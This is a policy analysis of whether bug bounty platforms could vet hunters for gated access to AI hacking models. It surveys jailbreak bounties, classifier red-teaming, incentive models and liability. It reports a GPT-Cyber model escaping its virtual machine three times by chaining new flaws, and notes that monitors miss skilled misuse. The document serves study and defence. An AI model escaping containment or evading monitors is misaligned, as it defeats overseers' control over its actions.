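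In March 2026, OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that aren't ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For example, it covers hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak their data, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade a ban or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to judge whether it can trust an account, which are weaknesses an attacker who wanted gated access would look for too.

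Nobody handpicks the participants in these public programs, and hunters test the same products that ordinary customers use. The programs therefore provide no evidence about whether a platform can choose trustworthy people.

### Selected hunters and unreleased safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many forbidden questions. Both companies keep jailbreaks out of the public programs described above and mostly invite selected people to look for them.

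In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic partnered with HackerOne on the program but took applications and chose the participants itself.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a test of automatic filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each, although the total could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers concluded that the filters had defended the model against universal jailbreaks.

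The filters did less well in a challenge that Anthropic ran with HackerOne from February 3 to 10, 2025, on a demonstration version of the same model. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline-universal one, and the other two with several separate jailbreaks.

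That May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program started with people from the earlier program and also took new applicants. When it ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a successor program that tested Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was in effect building its own list of proven testers, which reduces its need for a platform's assessment of them.

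OpenAI selects people in a similar way. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Even selected testers may want access for something other than testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes later tests in which bounty participants could send requests to the protected model from their own software. When the researchers counted attack queries, they included only users whose queries the filter had refused more than 5% of the time, reasoning that the others might not be red teaming. Attacking the filter usually triggers it much more often than using Claude for ordinary work does. But the rule would also exclude a tester whose jailbreak was good enough to rarely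 trigger the filter. A developer monitoring approved users of a hacking model would have the same difficulty, because the most skillful misuse may look like ordinary work.

### Reporting a jailbreak, but not hunting with the model

In July 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the general public. It also drafted a severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it

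- gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't
- works on many kinds of attack
- takes little effort to turn into a working attack
- is easy for attackers to find.

The scale rates a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

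At the time, Fable 5's filters were meant to block penetration testing, exploit development and bug bounty work. Anthropic planned to keep blocking them until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". A bug bounty hunter could report a way around the filters but was not supposed to use the model for hunting. In October, Anthropic introduced three access tiers to address that problem, and it checks the applicants itself.

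### Red teaming for hire

Platforms also sell AI red teaming as a service, and HackerOne uses the February challenge to advertise its own. Anthropic supplied the model for that challenge and paid the bounties. The testers prompted the model directly, but with its safeguards on, because Anthropic wanted them to attack the safeguards.

HackerOne can find people with the right skills through contests. It and the training site Hack The Box ran a ten-day competition in which players tried to manipulate AI models' answers or extract sensitive data. Bozdemir and Bertollo report in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* that 217 of the 504 people who registered, or 43%, took an active part. This is close to the 45% of Anthropic's invited testers who were active. A developer planning a trial with hunters should therefore expect fewer than half of the people it approves to contribute much. A contest also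 doesn't show how someone would behave with a model that could attack real systems.

In an article on Mythos, Bugcrowd describes its role as checking reports, dealing with hunters and providing penetration tests by independent experts. It argues that businesses need a credible outside view because AI testing can reinforce an organization's existing assumptions. Bugcrowd says 82% of its hunters use AI to work faster, but the article does not offer them access to Mythos.

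Developers can also hire outside testers without a platform. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security sprint with a company called Cathedral, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to attack its own defenses. OpenAI has far more control over this offensive use of its models than it would over a bounty hunter testing someone else's website, because it chose the firm, owns the systems under attack and has its own staff taking part.

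### HackerOne tests Mythos on its own code

On July 10, 2026, HackerOne joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne could use Claude Mythos 5 to secure its own systems, but not on clients' programs.

Aggarwal's *Project Glasswing* describes what HackerOne learned from 30 days of experiments in an isolated environment. On its first run, the model found a critical flaw of a kind that can let an attacker run code on a company's servers. The flaw came from three changes to HackerOne's code that were each safe on their own. The first accepted only values from a fixed list. The second, a later feature, accepted free-form input, which was safe where it was used. The third merged the two, so free-form input could reach code that had relied on the list. Engineers who reviewed each change separately would have had trouble seeing the problem.

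Attackers could not have exploited the flaw as HackerOne's systems were then set up, and the company fixed it in under 48 hours. But a few weeks of scanning produced hundreds of findings, and Aggarwal, HackerOne's chief product officer, warns that checking so many can become a bottleneck. HackerOne also changed the software that runs the model. A scan now fails if the model examined too little of the code, because a partial scan could otherwise look as thorough as a full one. HackerOne separately tracks findings that the model raised and then dismissed, because the model might otherwise dismiss a real flaw without anyone noticing.

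Anthropic gave HackerOne one of the most capable hacking models, but only to defend HackerOne's own systems. HackerOne was presumably among the Glasswing members that Anthropic (2026) moved to its highest tier in October, while independent bug hunters can apply only for the lowest tier.

### Why receiving a patch is less risky than prompting a model

In September 2026, HackerOne (2026) made OpenAI's cyber models available in three products that examine clients' code or help fix it. Clients choose whether to turn the models on, and their security teams receive each finding with a plan for fixing it.

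OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network gives partners two options similar to Anthropic's. Partners can offer a product integration that performs a limited task and provides selected results, or a managed service run by their own trained staff. Depending on the work, OpenAI may also require a defined testing scope, logging or human oversight.

Anthropic's reason for such limits is that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it toward harm. Users who receive only a patch or an alert have much less opportunity to do so.

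Suppose a dishonest employee at the shop from the first section wants to attack a competitor. With direct access to a hacking model, the employee could paste in some of the competitor's code and ask the model to find a flaw, then write an exploit. If the exploit failed, the employee could paste in the error message and ask the model to try again. With a scanning product, the employee would get a list of flaws in the shop's code and a fix for each. The employee couldn't choose another target or ask the model to turn a flaw into an attack, and most of the fixes would be useless against the competitor.

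Some risk remains. As with a model gateway, findings about widely used software can affect other companies, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a patch. The product must also prevent clients from scanning code that isn't theirs. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, is for code that the customer owns, and a person must approve every patch before the customer can apply it.

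None of this gives hunters access to the models. HackerOne calls hunters a separate layer of security that adds creativity and an understanding of context. It also promises not to use confidential reports or clients' vulnerability data to train generative AI models, or to let others do so. This partly addresses hunters' fear that they are training their replacements, though the promise doesn't mention Gateway traffic logs.

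### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. HackerOne and the security company Calif also take part. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI funds expert researchers and gives them its advanced models, while each project's maintainers set the priorities.

Trail of Bits' engineers use a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, directly. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that they worked on 19 projects in the first week, including Python and the download tool cURL. They proposed 64 code changes, and maintainers had already accepted 37. In one case, the model took less than a day to build a system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The firm estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three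 weeks.

By November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* counted 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%, but 1,376 still had no patch. Some maintainers said the reports were far more accurate than the AI-written ones they usually receive. One said the project had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, after a security audit the year before and many AI scans by other people.

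In *Patch the Planet*, Sherrets and Singh write that HackerOne provides the shared system for receiving, checking and tracking reports. HackerOne, OpenAI and skilled outside engineers therefore already work together on the same flaws, but HackerOne doesn't choose who uses the model. The engineers work for Trail of Bits, which can supervise them and answer to OpenAI for their work. HackerOne has no such control over independent hunters.

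Trail of Bits engineers also asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate it, and the model broke out three times. In the last escape, it found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working exploit. A platform that wants to contain a hacking model in a virtual workspace would therefore have to secure the workspace against the model as well as the hunter.

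### The nearest precedent

The early-access bounties come closest to brokered access. Strangers applied, the developer considered their skill and ethics, and a platform helped run the program. The table compares these bounties with the other arrangements that involve selection.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who uses the model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private jailbreak bounties | The AI developer | Selected hunters | On, for hunters to attack |
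| HackerOne in Project Glasswing | Anthropic approves HackerOne | HackerOne, on its own systems | Reduced |
| OpenAI's models in HackerOne's products | OpenAI approves HackerOne | HackerOne's software | Reduced, for limited tasks |
| Patch the Planet | OpenAI and its partner firms | The firms' researchers | Reduced |

There seems to be no public example of HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Synack or Intigriti choosing hunters to prompt a reduced-safeguard model from Google or any other developer. OpenAI's list of featured partners includes HackerOne but not the other three platforms. They could still have private agreements with OpenAI or another developer.

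Picking the wrong person does less harm in a jailbreak bounty than in brokered access. In 2024 Anthropic could invite half of its applicants because a dishonest tester still had to get past the filters. The worst likely outcome was that the tester found a jailbreak and kept it secret. A dishonest hunter with a less restricted hacking model could start collecting exploits on the first day. The bounties therefore show that a developer and a platform can manage a few hundred outside testers, but not that either can pick people who can be trusted with such a model.

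The developers also kept the decision for themselves, and they have a lot of experience reviewing applications. OpenAI reviewed more than 1,000 applications to its cybersecurity grant program in two years and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

The jailbreak bounties could still supply the first candidates for a trial. Reporting a universal jailbreak, like a long bounty record, is some evidence of both honesty and skill, and the developer sees it first-hand. A developer could give 20 such people supervised access to a less restricted model for a month, then compare their conduct with their HackerOne or Bugcrowd records. Twenty people would be too few to measure rare misconduct, but the trial would show whether the developer could learn anything new from the platform's records.

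A platform's best option under OpenAI's current rules is probably to offer a managed service. HackerOne could hire some of its hunters, train them and have them operate the model for clients. Independent hunters would be harder to include, because OpenAI generally bars members from passing access to anyone outside their organization. To include them, a platform would have to persuade OpenAI to treat them as part of the platform's team, and would probably have to accept responsibility for what they did.

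## Incentives, concentration and liability of a platform as broker

A platform that wanted to bring independent hunters into a gated program would probably have to answer for what those hunters did with the model. HackerOne's standard contract currently puts the risk of choosing a hunter on the client. How carefully a platform would vet hunters depends on how it earns money and how much it would lose by approving the wrong person.

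### How platforms earn money

HackerOne used to rely mainly on a share of each bounty. Its 2023 customer terms still set a default fee of 20%, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne*, but the company has since moved toward subscriptions. Hunters earned $89.1 million through HackerOne in the year to June 2026, so a 20% fee would have brought in about $18 million.

HackerOne lists a 12-month subscription at $500,000 on AWS Marketplace, though clients can negotiate the price. A client whose bounties exceed an agreed amount pays a "rewards overage fee". The listing is inconsistent about whether the subscription includes bounties up to that amount.

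HackerOne also sells penetration tests, code audits, AI red teaming and automated testing. In 2024 it said its penetration testing and AI red teaming business had grown 200% in 12 months. Venture capital investors own part of the company, which had raised nearly $160 million by January 2022. These investors expect growth, and approving users of AI models could become another product for HackerOne to sell.

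None of the large platforms seems to publish its revenue, so outsiders can't calculate market shares. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026), a HackerOne co-founder calls the company the largest platform for coordinating vulnerability reports. HackerOne also has far more registered accounts than Intigriti or YesWeHack, but many hunters use several platforms.

Spending within HackerOne is concentrated too. It manages more than 1,950 programs, and Red Hot Cyber reported that the top ten paid $21.6 million in the year to June 2025, or 27% of all bounties. The top 100 paid 63%. The companies running those programs are probably among HackerOne's most valuable customers, so a dispute with one of them would be expensive.

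### The flood of AI-written reports

HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. Rice put the share of valid, exploitable findings at about 25%, roughly the same as before. Valid and invalid reports therefore grew at about the same rate, and HackerOne had to sort through all of that month's reports to find about 12,000 valid ones.

Reports submitted to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. In response, Elastic built an AI system that checks a report for about $2 and agrees with human reviewers 85% of the time, according to its *Agents vs. agents*.

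Improving the quality of reports doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Daniel Stenberg, who created cURL, suspended its paid bounty in January over what he called "AI slop". On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he later described a "high quality chaos" that began around March, in which the reports had improved but kept arriving in large numbers.

Several other programs also paused or stopped paying:

| Program | Change in 2026 | Reason given |
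|---|---|---|
| cURL | Suspended bounties in January | Poor AI-written reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused in spring, later cut rewards | AI was changing the balance between finding flaws and fixing them |
| Nextcloud | Paused bounties in April | Many more low-quality reports |
| Intel | Replaced bounties with an unpaid program in September | None |
| Google's open-source program | Suspended bounties by October | Most automated reports were invalid |

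The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to protect shared software, had paid hunters more than $1.5 million since 2012 (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Its reward for a critical flaw later fell from $9,250 to $2,257 (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*). Intel had paid up to $100,000, but its unpaid program on Intigriti had still received 25 reports by September 29. Google plans to give an update on its program in early 2027 (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

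HackerOne's payouts kept rising in the first half of 2026, and Zorz reported that growth accelerated in the third quarter. But the number of reports grew faster than payouts, so the average payout per report fell.

HackerOne's figures conflict on whether clients are fixing more flaws. *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, by Aggarwal and Singh, found that the number fixed each month fell by about 46% in the year to March, while Rice reported a 19% rise. They may have counted different things. Both found a growing backlog, which helps HackerOne sell its products for checking and fixing flaws.

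The flood also changes what a reputation score measures. HackerOne's AI agents now process nearly half of all reports, mainly clear cases such as spam and duplicates, according to Lee. A person reviews an automatic closure if the hunter comments on it. The agents are part of Hai, a system that uses Claude to help validate reports, according to Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*. If Anthropic used HackerOne's scores to vet hunters, it might be relying partly on its own model's assessments of their work.

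### When a broker profits from saying yes

Suppose a broker earns a fee *f* for each hunter it approves. The hunter misuses the model with probability *p*, the misuse causes a loss *L*, and the broker bears a share *s* of that loss. The broker gains from approving the hunter when

*f* > *p* × *s* × *L*

Other people bear the rest of the loss, but they also benefit when an honest hunter finds flaws. Call that public benefit *b*, and assume the fee reflects what access is worth to whoever pays it. Approval is good for society when

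*f* + *b* > *p* × *L*

The table uses invented numbers: a fee of $50, a public benefit of $500 and a loss of $1 million.

| Chance of misuse | Expected loss | Good for society? | Broker bears 1% | Broker bears 10% | Broker bears 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | Yes | Approves | Approves | Rejects |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | No | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

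A broker that bears 1% of the loss approves the middle applicant because it earns $50 and expects to lose only $10. It also has little reason to investigate further, because a $30 check that halved this applicant's risk would save society $500 on average but save the broker only $5.

Making the broker pay for all losses makes it too cautious. It rejects even the safest applicant, because it would pay for any attack but gets none of the public benefit. Platforms' caution over sanctions has a similar cause. The broker's decisions match society's interests when it bears a share *f* / (*f* + *b*) of the loss, which is about 9% with these numbers.

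An AI developer could change the broker's incentives in several ways:

- *A flat fee.* The developer pays the same for every application, whatever the result. The broker no longer profits from approving people, but if it bears any of the loss, it does best by rejecting everyone. The developer would therefore have to check its rejections too.
- *A bond.* The broker deposits money and forfeits a fixed sum for each approved hunter who misuses the model. If this replaces its other liability and all misuse comes to light, the right sum is about $91,000 per incident. If only half comes to light, the sum doubles to about $182,000.
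- *An audit.* The developer re-examines one approval in ten and fines the broker for any that broke the agreed criteria. The broker that bears 1% expects to make $40 from the middle applicant, so a fine above $400 would remove the profit, provided the auditors always spot the mistake.
- *Shared liability.* The contract sets the broker's share of the loss at around 9%. This works only if investigators can trace an attack to the hunter and the broker has enough money to pay.

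An audit can be done without waiting for an attack, which matters because serious misuse is probably rare. But it can only test whether the broker followed the criteria, and nobody has shown that criteria such as a high reputation score predict honest use.

In practice, neither company would know *p* or *L* accurately, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction in which a payment scheme shifts the broker's incentives than for setting an exact price.

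A developer that vets its own users is also tempted to be lenient, because it earns money from each one. But it would probably bear more of the loss from an attack than a platform would, since customers and governments would blame its model.

### One broker or several

If HackerOne were the only broker, hunters it rejected would have nowhere else to apply, and one security failure could expose everyone's records. Several brokers would give hunters a choice, but dishonest applicants could look for the most lenient one. If each broker independently approved 20% of dishonest applicants, someone who tried three would have a 49% chance of being approved by at least one.

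Brokers could share their rejections to stop rejected applicants from trying one broker after another. A mistaken rejection would then affect a hunter beyond the broker that made it, much like a platform ban that also ended access to a model. A developer could instead require applicants to disclose earlier applications, and ask for a new review when two brokers disagree.

### Vetting people while selling their replacements

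Platforms increasingly sell automated testing that does part of a hunter's job. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague described the company's investment in tests that use the latest frontier models. Bugcrowd advertises Savant Pathseeker, its automated penetration tester, at the top of its help page for hunters.

Automated testers also compete for bounties. A tool from the company XBOW became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

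A platform that sold its own automated security tool could benefit from keeping the best models away from independent hunters. It could approve hunters slowly or offer them a weaker model than its own tool uses. Even if nobody planned this, managers would have little financial reason to fix delays caused by understaffed approvals while the tool was selling well.

The platform would also lose something, because hunters with better models would find more flaws for its clients. But under a subscription, it may not earn more from each extra report, and it has to pay to triage each one. Clients already complain about triage in reviews on AWS Marketplace. One wrote in October that it often ran months past the promised deadline. A platform with a backlog might reasonably prefer to receive fewer reports, even if the extra ones were good.

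The developer could detect favoritism by publishing waiting times and approval rates, and by requiring the platform to offer hunters the same model it uses for comparable work. The developer could also let hunters apply directly, so that a platform's refusal or delay wouldn't shut them out.

### Clients that are also suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI are clients of the platforms, and both supply models to HackerOne. They also sell their own security tools. HackerOne therefore has good reasons to keep both companies happy, and it might not defend a hunter whom either wanted to exclude.

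Suppose a bug bounty hunter reports a serious flaw in Claude through HackerOne and argues publicly with Anthropic over the bounty. The hunter then applies through HackerOne for access to a less restricted Claude model. HackerOne would be judging the application while handling the dispute, with Anthropic as its client in both. This conflict of interest would make HackerOne more likely to reject the hunter, whereas a fee per approval would make it more likely to approve. These incentives wouldn't reliably cancel out, because most applicants have no dispute with the developer.

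HackerOne's dependence on Anthropic also gives it a reason to vet hunters carefully. A broker that approved dishonest hunters could lose its own access to the developer's models, which might cost it far more than any bond. This threat is weaker if the developer also depends on the platform, for example to run its bug bounty. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by giving disputed applications to a reviewer who had no part in either company's bounty business.

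### A platform full of secrets

A platform holds reports of flaws that clients haven't fixed yet. As a broker, it would also know which hunters could use a hacking model and what they had found with it.

In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed that an employee had read hunters' reports on its platform and anonymously reported the same flaws to clients outside the platform, hoping to collect more bounties. HackerOne discovered this after a client received a threatening message and asked it to investigate. It found that the employee had contacted seven clients and received some bounties through a fake account. HackerOne identified the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours, then fired them.

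Better vetting of hunters could not have prevented this, because the employee had access to the reports through their job. An employee of a broker could do more damage by approving a fake hunter or selling a list of real ones. Requiring two people to approve each application would make it harder to approve a fake hunter. Limiting how many records each employee can open could reduce the risk of someone selling the list.

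Vendors can be a weak point even when a developer chooses its own users. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*.

A platform could also use hunters' secrets legally. HackerOne's general terms (2024) allowed it to use confidential information to improve its services, including "to train AI models", as long as this didn't disclose the information to unauthorized people. In September 2026, HackerOne promised not to train generative AI on confidential reports. As The CyberSec Guru points out, HackerOne can still have an AI model check a report, because a model can process a document without being trained on it.

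The promise is better for hunters than the 2024 clause, but it was made in a press release, which is easier to abandon than a contract. Even the 2024 contract let HackerOne change the terms by giving notice, and it treated hunters as having agreed if they kept using the platform without objecting in writing. Hunters who needed a broker to get access to the best models would find it hard to leave in protest.

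### Who pays after an attack

HackerOne's current customer terms give clients very little protection if a hunter causes harm. Under these terms, which took effect on May 11 (HackerOne, 2026), a reputation ranking is not "an endorsement of any type", and clients choose hunters "solely at the Customer's own risk". Unless HackerOne agrees otherwise in writing, clients can bring claims over a hunter's conduct only against the hunter.

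As early as 2016, HackerOne had clients agree not to seek any legal remedy from the company over hunters' actions (HackerOne, 2016). Bugcrowd's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2025) similarly describe its community as "independent Security Researchers".

Such terms make sense for ordinary bug bounties, where the client sets the scope and decides what to expose, but they would be strange for a broker, whose job is to tell developers which hunters to trust. In the formula, they put *s* close to zero, so the broker would profit from approving a risky applicant even if the fee were small. Claims against the hunter wouldn't help much either, since few hunters could pay for the damage from a $1 million attack.

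A developer could negotiate different terms, but it would also have to change the limit on damages. Under the 2024 general terms, HackerOne's total liability to a client could not exceed what the client had paid or owed it for the previous 12 months. If a developer paid $50 for each of 1,000 approvals in a year, the limit would be $50,000, or 5% of a $1 million loss. This is less than the 9% that gave the broker the right incentive. The terms also excluded lost profits, lost data and interrupted service, which would make up much of the damage from many attacks.

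HackerOne's current customer terms require clients to cover HackerOne's costs if a third party sues over something HackerOne or a hunter did at the client's request. If Anthropic asked HackerOne to vet hunters and a victim sued HackerOne over the vetting, HackerOne could argue that Anthropic owed it those costs.

Hunters have little protection if a platform wrongly rejects them. HackerOne's 2024 terms limited its total liability to a hunter to $1,000. Under that limit, a hunter who lost $20,000 of work to a wrongful rejection could recover at most a twentieth of it. A broker with such terms would risk little by rejecting honest people.

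These contracts don't bind outsiders. If a bounty hunter attacked a hospital that had never agreed to HackerOne's terms, the liability limits in those terms wouldn't apply to the hospital's claim. The hospital could sue the platform for negligence, but it would generally have to show that the platform owed it a duty of care and that poor vetting led to the attack. That would be difficult because the hunter chose to commit a crime. No court seems to have ruled on a bug bounty platform in this position.

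Insurance could help a small platform pay for a large loss, but it could also weaken the platform's incentive to prevent one. If insurance covered everything above the first $10,000, a platform fully liable for a $1 million loss would pay only 1% of it directly. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by raising the premium after each incident or requiring audits. To set a fair price, the insurer would need to know how often approved hunters misuse models, and nobody has published that figure.

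No public contract seems to show how Anthropic or OpenAI would divide such a loss with a platform. The developer should agree on the division with the platform before the first approval, because after an attack each company would have a strong reason to blame the other.

### The best case for each side

Platforms have records that a developer can't quickly recreate. A developer that ignores these records will reject some good hunters because their best work is confidential, and approve some people whom HackerOne has already disciplined.

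Platforms also reach hunters around the world who have no certificate and no employer to vouch for them. They have years of experience judging misconduct, including disputes over unclear scopes that a developer's staff might misread. Their procedures have serious flaws, but a developer starting from nothing would probably repeat many of them.

The main argument for developers vetting users themselves is control. A developer that already monitors its model doesn't have to share what it sees with a company that sells competing products, and users know who made the decision. The developer can also adjust its rules without renegotiating a contract when a new model turns out to be more dangerous than the last one.

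Direct vetting by the developer is also easier to secure, because each extra company adds staff, suppliers and databases that can fail. If a broker's check catches few people whom the developer's own check would miss, adding it mainly gives attackers more ways to get access.

| Job | Direct vetting | Platform evidence | Delegated vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish identity | Developer checks the document but may be unable to link a handle to a name | Developer checks the document; platform confirms the handle | Platform does both, and the developer must trust that nobody has taken over the account |
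| Judge trustworthiness | Developer sees mostly public work | Developer also sees private results and warnings | Platform decides, and its fees and business ties may affect the result |
| Limit and watch | Developer sees prompts but can't confirm permission to test | Developer sees prompts; platform confirms permission | Developer must still monitor use |
| Act on violations | Developer can act at once but may not know of a platform ban | Each tells the other about serious violations | Developer can cut off access, but hunters may not know which company should hear an appeal |

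Platform evidence looks best for all four jobs, mainly because the developer keeps control and gains information it lacks. But it requires a secure way to share records, and hunters who have never used a platform still need another way to qualify.

Liability is easier to assign if the platform vouches only for facts on record. It can guarantee that a hunter passed an identity check on a certain date and has no confirmed violation on record, but not how the hunter will behave next year. The platform should be liable if it carelessly gets one of those facts wrong. The developer could pay a flat fee for each record, so the platform would earn the same whether or not the record helped the hunter.

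Delegated vetting would make more sense if a developer had far more applicants than it could review. The developer could start by letting a platform approve hunters for a limited model, with a bond and regular audits. But Anthropic aims to decide on individual applications within two days, so it doesn't yet seem to need a platform for this.
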